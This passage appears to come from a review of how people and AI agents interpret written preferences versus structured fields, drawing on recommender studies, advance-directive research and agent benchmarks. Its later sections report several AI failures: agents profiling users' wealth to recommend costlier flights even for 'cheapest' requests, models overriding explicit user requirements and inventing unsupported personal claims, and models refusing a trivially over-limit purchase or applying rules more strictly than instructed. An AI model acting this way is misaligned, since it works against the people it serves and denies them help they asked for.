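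A filter can only use tags that someone has attached to the films, though. Zhou and colleagues mention requests that their test doesn't cover, such as "more intellectually stimulating recommendations" or a wish not to watch more than two films a week. Few catalogues would have a tag for either. Long keyword lists also become tiring to manage, which was one of Radlinski's reasons for proposing text.

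Some newer systems try to combine free text with structured fields. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) connects an editable text profile to a conventional recommender and uses tags in training. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) improved predictions by letting people correct named preferences on a scale that includes "aren't into" and "love". None of this work gave the same people both a text box and a set of sliders for the same correction, so it doesn't show which they would use better.

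### Whether people recognise themselves

A person can correct a profile only if they can tell what is wrong with it. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, tested this with 64 employees of Deezer, a music streaming service. Three language models wrote profiles from each person's top 15 tracks over periods from 30 days to a year. Each person rated how well 17 profiles matched their taste, without knowing that 12 were about them and 5 were about other people.

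Participants generally rated their own profiles higher than strangers' profiles. The length of the listening period made little difference to the ratings, but the choice of model did, even though all three models had the same data. One person gave 7 out of 7 to the profile by Google's Gemini and 4 to each of the others. Llama's profiles were the most popular on average. They often named artists and tracks, although the instructions said not to, and some people liked this.

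People with narrow tastes recognised themselves in their profiles more readily than people with broad ones, probably because 15 tracks can't represent a broad taste. Profiles with a lot of rap got lower ratings and those with a lot of metal got higher ones, even after the researchers adjusted for people's usual listening, their age and how varied their tastes were. The cause could be the track data or the way the models write about these genres. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study had 64 volunteers, all from one company, but a service that relied on such profiles might describe rap fans less well and leave them with more to correct.

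Participants' comments show what they would have corrected. Some profiles included tracks that don't exist or described an electronic act as a rock band. Others inferred a genre preference from a single song. One person was sad to see no mention of Carioca funk and Afrobeat, which they love but seldom play because they don't know how to find good tracks. A listening history would not reveal that preference, but a recommender that knew about it could help them find those tracks.

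People's ratings of the profiles were only weakly related to how well they worked in a recommender. If the same is true of agents, Ana's approval of a summary is poor evidence that her agent will choose well with it, so the agent still needs testing on held-out choices. Sguerra and colleagues suggest that services could write one profile for the user to read and another for the recommender. This might improve both, but the person would then be correcting a text that the recommender doesn't use, which would give up the main advantage of Radlinski's proposal.

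### Asking about one film

A person can also tell the system how much they expect to like a particular item, instead of checking a general profile. The film site MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they would rate films they hadn't seen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), who also compared PRISM's sliders with people's ratings, analysed these guesses in *You Know What You Will Like*. They found 551 guesses, from 277 members, where the member gave the film a real rating at least a day later.

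The guesses correlated at 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained. Adding the guess to all the data the software already had reduced the squared error by 26%. A summary of someone's guesses about other films could not replace their guess about the film itself. People may have seen the trailer or heard about the film from a friend, and neither their ratings nor a general account of their taste would include that.

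People's advantage over the recommenders has limits. The trained recommenders did about as well as the person at predicting which of two films that person would rate higher. They also matched or beat people on old films with many ratings. The 551 guesses are a small, self-selected part of the 26,020 that members made, since people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for this.

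Members did not respond to 98.8% of the prompts. Ana's agent should therefore save such questions for unfamiliar operators or unusual journeys, when her past bookings are least useful.

### How far evidence about taste applies to values

Wanting to see a film is a preference, and a recommender rarely needs to know the reason. The stakes in these studies were also much lower than in Ana's bookings. A bad suggestion wastes the viewer's evening, but a wrong booking could leave Ana's father eating alone. Her bookings also affect train crews and cleaners, whose treatment is one of the things she values.

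Recommender researchers also usually judge a profile by how well it predicts what the person watches or plays next, but people don't always live up to their values. Sanner and colleagues cite earlier work in which people subscribed to podcasts they aspired to hear and then listened to different ones. A profile that included those aspirations would lead to worse predictions, although it might describe the person's values better. If Ana wrote that she wanted to fly less after a year of frequent flying, a system trained only to predict her bookings would learn to ignore that statement.

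Apart from the paragraphs in Sanner's study, most of the profiles in these studies came from behaviour, and software made the edits in the main tests. There is much less evidence on people correcting an account of their own values, and the response rate at MovieLens suggests that many wouldn't open a settings page to do it. Ana's agent could instead show her the sentence it is relying on when she approves a booking. If it offered her first class "because you want people to be treated decently", she would see the mistake at once.

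## How human readers interpret written wishes: evidence from advance directives

An unconscious patient can't stop a wrong decision the way Ana can stop a wrong booking, so the people who decide for the patient depend on what the patient wrote or said earlier. This makes advance directives a good test of written instructions. People have used them for decades, and researchers can show one to relatives or doctors while its author can still say what they want.

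### What directives contain

The best-known kind is the living will, in which people record their wishes about end-of-life care. Some are in the patient's own words, but most come from a form. Hospitals also use medical orders, and a patient can appoint a surrogate with or without giving them instructions. The examples here are invented:

| Format | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values statement | What matters to the patient, often as free text | "I don't want to live longer if I can't recognise my children" |
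| Treatment checkboxes | A yes or no to each treatment in each scenario | Irreversible coma: ventilator, no; antibiotics, yes |
| Medical order | Instructions from a clinician to other clinicians | No resuscitation; limited other treatment |
| Appointment of a surrogate | The name of the person who will decide | "My daughter Clara" |

A living will covers a future situation that may never arise, while a medical order applies now. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Understanding Living Wills and DNR Orders* (2008) explains that a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order directs clinicians not to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops. It doesn't rule out other treatment. A patient whom staff should try to resuscitate is "full code". An American form called POLST (Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment) records both the decision about resuscitation and how much other treatment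 to give.

Living wills usually apply in only a few circumstances. *Hope for the Future* gives imminent death and a persistent vegetative state as examples. A living will may not cover a patient who has had a bad stroke but isn't dying.

### Surrogates with and without a directive

*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto et al., 2001) tested whether a directive helps surrogates predict what patients want. The researchers recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or older, each of whom chose a surrogate, usually a spouse (62%) or a child (29%). Each surrogate predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine illness scenarios, for a total of 36 predictions.

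The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to five groups. Surrogates in the control group made their predictions without a directive. In the other four groups, the patient completed a directive and the surrogate read it before making predictions. Two of these groups used a directive based on scenarios and two used one based on the patient's values. For each kind of directive, the pairs in one group also discussed it first.

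None of the four combinations significantly improved accuracy in any scenario or for any treatment. *Enough* (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004), a review of research on living wills, reports that surrogates were right about 70% of the time whether or not they had seen a directive. The trial had only about 80 pairs in each group, so it could have missed a small improvement. It also compared directives that asked about different things, rather than comparing free text with structured fields.

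When the patient had no earlier directive, discussion made both patient and surrogate feel that the surrogate understood the patient better, but it did not make the surrogate more accurate.

The 70% accuracy is typical. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed the research on surrogates' predictions and found that they were wrong in about a third of cases. Perfect accuracy isn't realistic, since patients sometimes change their minds, but directives still had plenty of room to improve the predictions.

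One likely reason directives didn't improve relatives' predictions is that a husband or daughter already knows much of what the patient would write. Fagerlin and Schneider describe a study that supports this explanation. Directives improved the predictions of emergency doctors, who had never met the patients, but not those of the patients' primary care doctors.

Surrogates may also decide based on their own values. In *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey about End-of-Life Care Choices* (Goldberg, Macis and colleagues, 2025), 3,931 Americans explained how they had chosen care for an imaginary patient. Many relied on their own values or experiences rather than the patient's stated wishes. When those wishes were unclear, respondents tended to choose what they would want for themselves.

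### Does a longer discussion help?

Ditto's surrogates might have done better with a doctor to guide the discussion. Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022), in *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, tested this with 58 patient-caregiver pairs at a palliative care service. Patients filled in Portugal's official directive, which has 12 yes-or-no items, and caregivers separately filled it in on the patient's behalf. A palliative care doctor then met each pair for 40 to 50 minutes, going through the patient's answers with half of the pairs and assessing the patient's symptoms with the other half. The caregivers filled in the form again a month later.

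Averaged over the 12 items, agreement rose from 70% to 77% in the discussion group and fell from 72% to 69% in the control group. No change on an individual item was statistically significant, and with 29 pairs in each group, one pair changing its answer changes agreement on an item by more than three percentage points. The result is compatible with a useful improvement or with none. The caregivers had also heard their patients' answers to the same questions a month before, so any improvement might come from remembering those answers and might not extend to new situations.

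Agreement also varied widely between items, which the average doesn't show. On pain relief and palliative care, it was at least 97% from the start, almost certainly because nearly everyone wanted both, so a surrogate could get those right without knowing the patient. On refusing experimental treatment, agreement in the discussion group began at 45%, which is worse than a coin toss. As with the predictions in Park's study, a surrogate's score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the most common answer would be right.

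Earlier trials of discussion were no more encouraging. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* describes one in which 30 older women discussed their values with their surrogates before the surrogates made 30 hypothetical decisions. On 27 of those decisions, agreement was not significantly higher than among pairs who had no such discussion.

### Doctors who read the same text

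Doctors may seem better placed than relatives to follow a directive, because they know what the treatments involve and are less attached to the patient. Smirdec, Jourdain and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of advance directives on the variability between intensivists*, tested this in France with directives that eight seriously ill patients wrote for the study. A doctor met each patient, typically for about an hour and a half, and showed them a video about intensive care. The patients then wrote their wishes in the free-text boxes of the official French form.

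The readers were 123 intensive care specialists. They answered ten questions about each patient, such as whether to use a ventilator or start dialysis. They first saw only the patient's medical and personal details, then answered again at least two weeks later with the directive as well. Each decision to forgo a treatment scored one point and each partial decision half a point, so a score of 10 meant forgoing everything.

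The average score rose from 4.92 to 6.02, so the directives did influence the doctors, but the doctors still disagreed about as much as before. The researchers measured disagreement by dividing the standard deviation by the average. This ratio fell from 0.56 to 0.46, but only because the average rose. The standard deviation was about 2.8 points both times (0.56 × 4.92 and 0.46 × 6.02).

Average scores for the eight patients were also closer together after the doctors read the directives, ranging from 3.7 to 8.2, compared with 2.4 to 8.4 before. The doctors may have taken the existence of a directive as a general sign that the patient wanted less treatment, and paid less attention to what each person had written. The patients may also have had similar wishes. The study can't show which explanation is right, or whether the higher scores were closer to the patients' wishes, because it compared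 the doctors with one another and not with what the patients would have chosen in the same scenarios.

The texts left much to interpret. They totaled 4,091 words, about 500 per patient, and most of the recurring themes were about the end of life, unwanted treatment, and fear of pain and of losing autonomy. Despite the video, patients rarely gave specific instructions about life-sustaining treatments. A doctor who reads that a patient fears losing their autonomy still has to decide whether that patient would accept two weeks of dialysis.

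### Directives that don't match their authors

Even a perfect reader can't follow wishes that the directive leaves out or gets wrong. Nauck, Becker and colleagues (2014), in *To what extent are the wishes of a signatory reflected*, interviewed 53 Germans aged 55 to 70 who had signed a directive at least three months earlier. Twenty were healthy, 17 had a chronic illness and 16 were receiving palliative care. The researchers asked each person what they wanted and whether they had put it in the directive, then compared the answers with the document.

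Of the 53 people, 28 had at least one specific mismatch between their statements and their directive. One person wanted effective pain control "no matter what happens" but had signed a refusal of every kind of treatment. Another would refuse further treatment if they lost their legs or became paraplegic, but their directive mentioned neither. A third said two sons would make the decisions, but the document named a husband who had died three years before. Not every mismatch would affect care; one person, for example, had only overestimated how often they had signed the document.

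The mismatches might have come from people changing their minds after they signed. To guard against this, the interviewers asked participants what they had put in their directives, and several of the mistakes were about what the document said. Most participants said they had read it carefully before the interview, but they still hadn't noticed the problems. Only two of the 53 had taken a doctor's advice when writing it.

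The forms explain some of this. Only two people had written the whole directive in their own words, and the others had mostly used standard forms or combined passages from several. One person had filled in three complete forms to show how much the subject mattered to them, and the three contradicted one another. But the forms often had space for free text, and people hardly used it. When they did, they typically wrote phrases such as "I want to die with dignity", from which a doctor can't tell whether to insert a feeding tube.

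These phrases appeared in both the interviews and the directives, so the two would agree in a simple comparison. Nauck and colleagues therefore counted such cases separately from specific agreement. Similarly, someone checking Ana's paragraph against her conversation would find "treated decently" in both but would not learn that she means the cleaners.

Such errors also occur in medical orders. PSNet's *TRIAD XII* (2019), a summary on a US patient-safety site, describes a study at one hospital that compared patients' do-not-resuscitate (DNR) and Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment (POLST) records with the treatment they said they wanted. The two differed for 44% of patients. More than a third of those patients had their DNR order withdrawn as a result.

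### How clinicians misread fields

Smirdec and colleagues think that free text may have caused some of the disagreement between their intensivists, and that checkboxes with medical terms would leave less to interpret. They cite research in which raters agreed closely about each section of the POLST form when the choice was a simple yes or no. The TRIAD surveys, led by the emergency physician Ferdinando Mirarchi, suggest that clinicians may agree less when they apply a document to a patient in an emergency.

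The most common mistake is to treat a living will as a DNR order. American Medical News (2012) reports that in a survey of 768 residents and faculty at training institutions in 34 states, 78% of physicians made this mistake. In another survey, with about 10,000 respondents, 41% correctly identified a patient as full code, 44% thought the patient had a DNR order, and 16% didn't know.

KFF Health News describes one of Mirarchi's test cases, in which an otherwise healthy 46-year-old woman has a heart attack and her heart stops in the emergency room. She has a living will that refuses all potentially lifesaving treatment. The will doesn't apply because she has no terminal condition, but only 43% of more than 700 doctors said they would intervene. A doctor who made this mistake could have understood her refusal but overlooked that it applied only if she had a terminal condition.

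Clinicians also read too much into a real DNR order. Most respondents to the larger survey thought patients with one should receive much less care than the order implies. About 20% made the opposite mistake and said they would defibrillate a patient with a clear DNR order. The code "DNR" has one precise meaning, but many readers seem to think it describes a patient who wants little treatment. An agent would make a similar mistake if it always booked the cheapest ticket because it took Ana's maximum price of 150 to mean that she is thrifty.

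Mirarchi's team then tried adding the patient's own explanation. *TRIAD VIII* (2017) sent 1,366 doctors one of two versions of a survey at random, and 54% responded. Both versions contained living wills and POLST forms for critically ill patients in nine scenarios, but one also included a video message from the patient. The doctors reached a consensus on code status in two scenarios with the documents alone and in four with the videos. The videos significantly changed the answers in seven of the nine scenarios, by 9 to 62 percentage points.

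Video probably isn't essential to this result. The messages also added information, and a written explanation with the same content might have worked too. The abstract also reports how far doctors agreed, not how often they were right. Still, effects as large as 62 points show how much a reader's interpretation of a coded form can depend on what comes with it.

Making the fields more specific to the patient's illness may also help. The German pilot trial *SpezPat* compared a general directive with one designed for people with lung cancer. In most scenarios, doctors who read the lung cancer version made choices closer to the patient's own. The sample was small and the researchers want a larger trial to confirm the result, but the result agrees with the evidence that interviews helped most when they covered the decisions to be predicted.

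### Which forms doctors choose

Family doctors often help people choose an advance directive form, long before an intensivist reads it. Otte, Elger and colleagues (2016), in *The utility of standardized advance directives*, interviewed 23 general practitioners in Switzerland. Three kinds of form are common there. The shortest only appoints a surrogate, a longer one adds checkboxes about life-prolonging treatment, and the longest also has space for a personal statement.

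The doctors mostly used the shortest form for healthy patients. They doubted that someone who is well can realistically imagine being unable to swallow after a stroke, and some wanted to avoid the burden of talking about terminal illness. They used the checkboxes mainly for patients with a progressing disease, for whom questions such as whether to treat pneumonia with antibiotics are no longer abstract. Even then, one doctor advised patients to make many changes to the form because so many of its situations were hypothetical.

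The doctors knew about the form with a personal statement but didn't actively use it. Many considered it essential to learn what a patient valued, but they did so in conversation and used the form mainly to start that conversation. They rarely wrote down what they had learned. A family doctor who has known a patient for 20 years may not need notes, but a hospital doctor meeting the patient for the first time would have only the checkboxes.

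### The case against living wills

Fagerlin and Schneider argue that no improvement in the forms could justify promoting living wills to everyone. For the policy to work, they write, people must have a living will, know what they will want, state it clearly and get the document to the decision-makers, and the decision-makers must understand and follow it.

"Enough: The Failure of the Living Will", by Fagerlin and Schneider, finds evidence of failure at every step. About 18% of Americans had a living will, despite decades of encouragement. In one study of 201 older people, 12% accepted a treatment when it was described negatively, 18% when it was described in the wording of an existing directive, and 30% when it was described positively. When Schneider asked people with living wills what the documents contained, they usually said only that they didn't want to be a vegetable. In a review of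 the hospital charts of 182 patients with living wills, only 26% accurately recorded information about the directive, and 16% contained the form.

One study asked whether doctors would follow a patient's directive when the patient had given specific instructions, named a surrogate and discussed the matter beforehand. All of the doctors were willing to withhold resuscitation, 82% would withhold artificial nutrition and 80% antibiotics, but only 13% would withhold pain medication. They apparently followed an instruction more readily when it seemed reasonable to them. Doctors who use their judgment this way can defeat a patient's wishes, but they can also make up for a badly written directive. One German who had refused all treatment but wanted effective pain control would have been better off with a doctor who didn't take the refusal literally.

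Fagerlin and Schneider also think that fixing one fault in the forms creates another. Early living wills were too vague to apply. Later ones listed particular treatments, which forced people to answer more questions than they could understand. "Values histories" then asked about patients' general beliefs and, in their view, produced platitudes that no doctor could base a decision on. Anyone designing a profile for Ana has the same choice between broad statements and long lists.

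They recommend a durable power of attorney, a legal document that appoints a surrogate. It is cheap, and the patient makes one familiar decision and leaves the medical decisions to someone who will know the actual diagnosis. They would still consider a living will for a patient who faces an imminent crisis and has strong, specific wishes.

This argument is stronger against universal living wills than against written wishes in general. Its evidence on how accurately surrogates read directives comes from Ditto's trial, where the readers were mostly close family. The emergency doctors did benefit from directives. A power of attorney also gives the decision to someone who, judging by the same trial, will mispredict the patient's choice about three times in ten.

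But accuracy may not be what every patient cares about most. In two large American studies, 71% and 78% of patients preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor, even if that meant not following their own stated preferences. For these patients, a surrogate who chooses differently from them hasn't necessarily failed.

Some doctors and researchers reply that directives can still be useful if they are meant to prepare the surrogate for decisions that nobody can specify in advance. Otte and colleagues recommend that once a disease is progressing, patients should back up the appointment of a surrogate with a written statement of their values. Smirdec and colleagues suggest using checkboxes for simple decisions such as resuscitation, and free text for treatments such as dialysis that depend on the circumstances. A surrogate who had helped write the text could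 explain it to the doctors.

Some evidence suggests that people like this approach. *Virtual, Nurse-Led Early Primary Palliative Care Intervention (ELICIT) for Community-Dwelling Older Adults* describes a directive written as a simple letter about what matters most to the patient. People found it easier to read and thought it reflected their priorities better. When patients and surrogates completed it together, they usually settled disagreements in favour of the patient's original wishes. But both people were there to talk, and pairs in Ditto's study also felt better after a discussion that didn't improve the surrogate's predictions. According to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, no method has reliably improved surrogates' accuracy or reduced the burden on them.

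### Language models as readers of medical wishes

Researchers have begun to use language models on texts about end-of-life care. Goldberg and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o all 3,931 explanations from their survey, along with a list of categories they had developed by reading the first 200. The model produced themes in under ten seconds, though preparing the data and checking the output took several weeks. Its themes closely matched the ones people had found. This test was much easier than reading a directive for a surrogate, because a model can misread many individual answers and still identify the main themes of thousands, whereas a patient's doctor needs to interpret a single one correctly.

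A proposed system called P4 would try to predict what an individual patient wants. Its designers would train a language model on material such as the patient's health records, transcripts of conversations with doctors and perhaps social media posts. Brian Earp, a bioethicist working on the project, told Kusterbeck, a reporter for the medical publisher Relias Media, that P4 was still mostly theoretical. He said surrogates and doctors should give its predictions some weight without following them blindly.

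Surrogates' accuracy of about 70% would be an obvious benchmark for such a system, provided both were tested on the same scenarios. The medical records used for training would also need checking. If a patient's chart contains a DNR order they never wanted, as charts at the hospital in *TRIAD XII* often seemed to, a model trained on it would learn that the patient preferred not to be resuscitated.

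Ditto's result is less discouraging for Ana's agent than it looks. An agent that has just started working for her is closer to the emergency doctor than to a spouse, because it knows almost nothing about her except what she has written. So her description could help it a lot even if it would teach her husband nothing. The German study is more worrying for her, because it found faults in the documents themselves. A better reader might notice that a directive contradicts itself, but couldn't know about paraplegia if the patient never mentioned it.

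The 123 intensivists had their own habits and convictions, and they disagreed, so a patient's treatment could depend on who was on duty. But if thousands of people use agents built on one model, the agents may interpret a phrase such as "treated decently" in much the same way every time. Although that would make bookings more predictable, a wrong interpretation would affect everyone who used the phrase, and comparing the agents' answers wouldn't reveal it.

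Ana has a large advantage over a patient in intensive care because her agent can usually ask her what she wants. Smirdec and colleagues propose a similar check for directives, in which patients see what a sample of intensivists would decide after reading their text and revise it until the decisions match their own. This would be slow and expensive with doctors, but Ana's agent could show her within a minute what it would book for ten imaginary trips based on her paragraph, including one with her son and one on a Friday evening. She could then rewrite any sentence that had led to a wrong choice before the agent spent any of her money.

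## How AI agents misread text and fields

Trial bookings would catch some misreadings more easily than others. If Ana's agent misreads "treated decently" as being about passengers, it will book first class and she will notice. If it shows her more expensive trains because it has inferred that she can afford them, each booking may look reasonable.

### A vague word filled in from other data

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, looked for this second kind of error in 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. They invented 32 users to cover every combination of two options each for finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Agents searched a fixed list of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, priced from $91 to $883, and recommended five. The agents did the same with 200 health insurance plans and 200 doctoral programmes in computer science.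 Rich and poor users made identical requests, so any difference in the recommendations they received had to come from what the agent had looked up in their profile or email.

When agents could look up the whole profile, 8 of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to rich users than to poor ones in every kind of purchase that gave reliable results. Averaged over four requests, the flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to rich users cost $198 more than those it recommended to poor users, the largest gap of any model. The gap with GPT-5.5 was $92. Rich users' flights cost $85 more on average than when the agent knew nothing about the user, and poor users' flights cost $51 less. Larger models didn't reliably have smaller gaps. The gap was $13 with GPT-5-nano, $74 with GPT-5-mini and $107 with GPT-5.

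Recommending more expensive flights to rich users could sometimes be good service. A user who says only "Find me a flight" hasn't stated a price preference, and a rich one may well want a better seat. The practice is harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest flight. For that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was $21 with GPT-5 and $20 with Claude Opus 4.8, so the model with the largest gap overall nearly closed it when users asked for the cheapest flight. An average above the cheapest fare of $91 isn't a mistake in itself, because the agent had to list five flights, but the five cheapest flights are the same for rich and poor users.

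Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model given a person's profile may take "cheapest" to mean cheapest for someone as wealthy as that person, though they didn't test this explanation. "Cheapest" is about as clear as a word for price can be, so Ana's "I don't mind paying more" leaves an agent that has seen her bank statements much more room for interpretation.

A numerical limit worked better. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap was close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The limit itself partly explains this, since an agent that obeys it can only recommend flights between $91 and $200, so the gap can't exceed $109. The result is a good reason for Ana to add a number to her sentence, but it doesn't show that models understand numbers better than words.

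The researchers also blocked one field of the profile at a time. The table shows the gap in flight prices, in dollars, for three of the models:

| Blocked field | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 198 | 177 |
| Finances | −11 | 4 | 17 |
| Job | 117 | 224 | 197 |
| Health | 92 | 176 | 155 |
| Life events | 113 | 214 | 178 |
| Neighbourhood | 119 | 214 | 178 |

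Blocking the financial field nearly removed the gap for all 13 models, while blocking any other field left most of it in place and sometimes increased it. With GPT-5.5, blocking the job field raised the gap for insurance from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model then relied more on the financial field.

A blocked field protects the user only if the same information isn't available elsewhere. In separate runs, agents had no profile but could read ten emails, including a tax notice that mentioned capital gains. The gap for flights was $59 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $91 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agents could open only two emails, the gap grew to $248 and $175. Gemini nearly always chose the two about money, so no other emails weakened their effect. But a model can find such information without acting on it. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of runs, yet its gap was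 only $13.

The users, emails and price lists were invented, and wealth had only two levels, which may exaggerate its effect. Each test was a single request under neutral instructions, so the results don't cover agents that have long-term memory or are told not to profile their users. Priyanshu and colleagues dropped 5 of the 39 combinations of model and purchase because the models often made up items or prices. They didn't measure whether anyone was worse off, so only the requests that stated an aim show the agent working against the user.

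Models also fill gaps in the information they are given about a user when they write personalised content. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models, giving them three facts about each user. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the personalised claims had no support in those facts.

### A preference applied where it doesn't belong

A clear preference can still be irrelevant to the task. In a constructed example from *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a user who puts convenience before price asks whether DHL delivers to home addresses in Hoi An. In the bad reply, the agent answers yes, then promotes the service's convenience by adding that DHL handles the package the whole way, though the user asked only a factual question.

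*BenchPreS* (2026) tested whether models with stored preferences leave them out when they don't fit. Someone who likes jokes probably doesn't want them in a letter to the tax office. Models that applied preferences more often where they belonged also applied them more often where they didn't, so the models seem to differ in how strongly they follow preferences in general rather than in how well they distinguish the two situations. Reasoning before the answer and instructions to be selective both changed how often models applied preferences, but neither solved the problem.

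There are two proposed explanations for why models apply preferences that are irrelevant. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) separates the decision to apply or suppress each preference from the reply, and attributes the errors to a bias towards applying preferences that arises when the model generates text. On this account, a model could correctly label Ana's love of trains as irrelevant and then mention it anyway. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that models give more attention to stored memories than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length. Attention here means the numerical weights a model puts on different parts of its input, which are only a rough guide to what caused a reply.

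### A standing profile that overrides the request

A stored preference can also be relevant to the task but conflict with what the person has just asked for. *Beyond Preference Following* (Ji, Sun and Lu, 2026) paired each of 64 rewriting tasks with four stored preferences. In one task, the user wants a notice saying that a workshop has moved to Room 6, and suggests opening with the new room and time. A stored preference for explaining the reason first competes with that suggestion. Other preferences fit the request completely, break one of its requirements, or concern something else.

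Three models did every task without a profile and with three versions of one: the preference alone, the preference among others, and the preference among others with irrelevant personal details added. The second column below shows how often replies met the requirements and also followed a competing preference. The third shows how often replies followed a preference and failed the requirements when the two contradicted each other.

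| Model | Met both | Harmful override | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 67.7% | 0% | −0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 67.2% | 9.9% | −0.29 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 76.6% | 1.0% | −0.46 |

GPT and DeepSeek look the same in the second column but very different in the third. In one task, DeepSeek turned quotations into indirect speech although the user had required the exact words. In another, it added a figurative note that the request forbade. There were 21 such overrides among 576 replies. In all 21 cases, the same model had met the requirements when it had no profile, so the profile is the likely cause, though Ji and colleagues don't claim to have proved this for each error.

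The last column covers competing preferences. It compares the quality of replies that met both demands with that of the same model's replies without a profile, on a five-point scale. Gemini met both demands most often and lost the most quality. In the workshop example, a notice can contain every required fact and still make people read about floor repairs before they learn where to go. Similarly, if Ana asks for a quick way to a hospital appointment, an agent could pick a slow train run by a decent employer and still meet both wishes on a checklist.

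Ji and colleagues found no confirmed case of a model applying an unrelated preference, although 51 of 576 judgments on this were unclear. This looks much better than the results of *BenchPreS*. One possible reason is that the preferences in Ji and colleagues' study included their scope, with openings such as "For room relocation notices". An agent can't tell from Ana's "I'd rather take the train" whether it applies to the business trips she books for colleagues, so she might add "when I travel".

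The benchmark has only 64 tasks, all about rewriting text, and one language model judged most aspects of the replies. Its conflicts were deliberately created, so 9.9% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. The tests always give priority to the explicit request, which wouldn't always suit Ana. If she asks for the last train home on a Friday, her agent should remind her of the dinner before doing what she asks.

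### An inference the agent fails to make

Sometimes the description contains what the agent needs, but only indirectly. *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 3,504 invented people and their 12,239 conversations with a chatbot, on topics such as sport or work. The model has to help one of these people through a distressing event, using a way of coping that suits their personality. To do this, it must infer the personality from the person's conversations and know which ways of coping tend to go with it.

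Six open-weight models chose the expected approach an average of 21.5% of the time without any history, 18.4% with the whole history, and 24.2% with a summary of it. After further training on thousands of examples, replies read more like the reference answers but used the expected approach only 18.0% of the time.

After the same kind of training, two models got every case right when the researchers added a sentence stating the preference, such as "I prefer to regulate my emotions via reappraisal". When the researchers made the personality and the choice among suitable approaches easy to determine, but left the models to connect the two, accuracy was 57% for one model and 68% for the other. The models therefore had more trouble working out what the relevant passage implied than finding it.

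A second task asked whether a person's job matched their interests, according to a psychological theory with six types of interest. Accuracy was 62% with the summary and 84% with trained models, compared with 50% for guessing. The poor results on coping therefore don't mean that training never teaches such connections.

The expected answers in this benchmark come from average tendencies in psychological research. A real person with the same personality might want something else, and Jiang and colleagues warn that such patterns should never override what a user says directly. An agent that scored well could still be stereotyping people. The models tested were also well behind the best available in 2026. The test does support stating a preference outright when possible. Ana's agent might infer from "not when my son is with me" that he finds long journeys hard, and so avoid a six-hour coach,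 but she could write that he gets restless after two hours.

### A field applied against its purpose

An agent can follow a limit exactly and still do something that the person who set it would think absurd. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), a friend needs flour for a birthday cake, and the shop's price is one cent above the friend's limit. In the study, 92.3% of human participants bought the flour, while language models almost always refused. People became less willing to make an exception as the price rose further above the limit, but the models' refusal rate stayed about the same.

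*From Literal to Liberal* (2025) describes a harder case. A company's purchasing agent has a strict budget of $1,500 for equipment, and the exact model it needs costs $1,501.50, including a compulsory environmental tax. The friend would obviously want the flour, but a finance department may have reasons for its limit that the agent can't see, and a person in that job would probably ask. Ana's 150 could be either kind of limit. Spending 150.50 is fine if 150 is just what she feels like paying, but may not be if it is all her employer will reimburse.

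The models in the flour study date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may be more flexible. The friend stated the flour limit rather than entering it in a form, so literal reading isn't limited to fields. Fields do make it more likely, though, because they usually leave out the purpose. Unlike the flour limit, Ana's Friday block is too loose, because it allows the 17:55 arrival that would make her late.

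Specifying a purpose seems to help agents interpret unclear fields. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes an agent working with customer records in which the consent field was sometimes blank or said "verbal - to confirm". The agent judged such records reliably only when it knew the purpose. It then refused to count these customers as having agreed to marketing. In one run it was stricter than its instructions and also left out three people whose records said they had consented but gave no date.

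### The same content in different formats

Some of these errors might come from the layout of a description rather than its content. Eliav (2026) tested this in *Prompt Design at Scale* by giving five models the same rules as plain text, as a bulleted list with headings, as flowing prose and as a table. The models had to write a short essay that obeyed all the rules, which included a word count, a fixed closing sentence and a list of forbidden words.

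When 40 or 80 rules were written as prose or tables, compliance stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the plain-text rate for four of the models. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose compliance with 40 rules was 18 points lower with prose than with plain text, often because it printed a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay. Bulleted lists gave no model a reliable advantage. For most models, moving the rules between the developer's instructions and the user's message affected compliance more than switching between bullets and plain text, but it raised compliance for some and lowered it for others.

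*Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) gave one model the same software requirements as prose and as JSON, a format that stores information in labelled fields, and found a negligible difference in how often the code worked. In *PromptResponse* (2026), which also used programming tasks, JSON made the wording of answers more consistent but didn't significantly change how many passed their tests.

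Structure seems to help small models more than large ones. *EffGen* (2026) compared instructions written as a paragraph with instructions written as bullet points, using five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. Bullet points raised the score of the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) by 5.8 points and that of the largest (32 billion) by 1.6 points. All five models belong to the same generation, so this is evidence about size rather than age.

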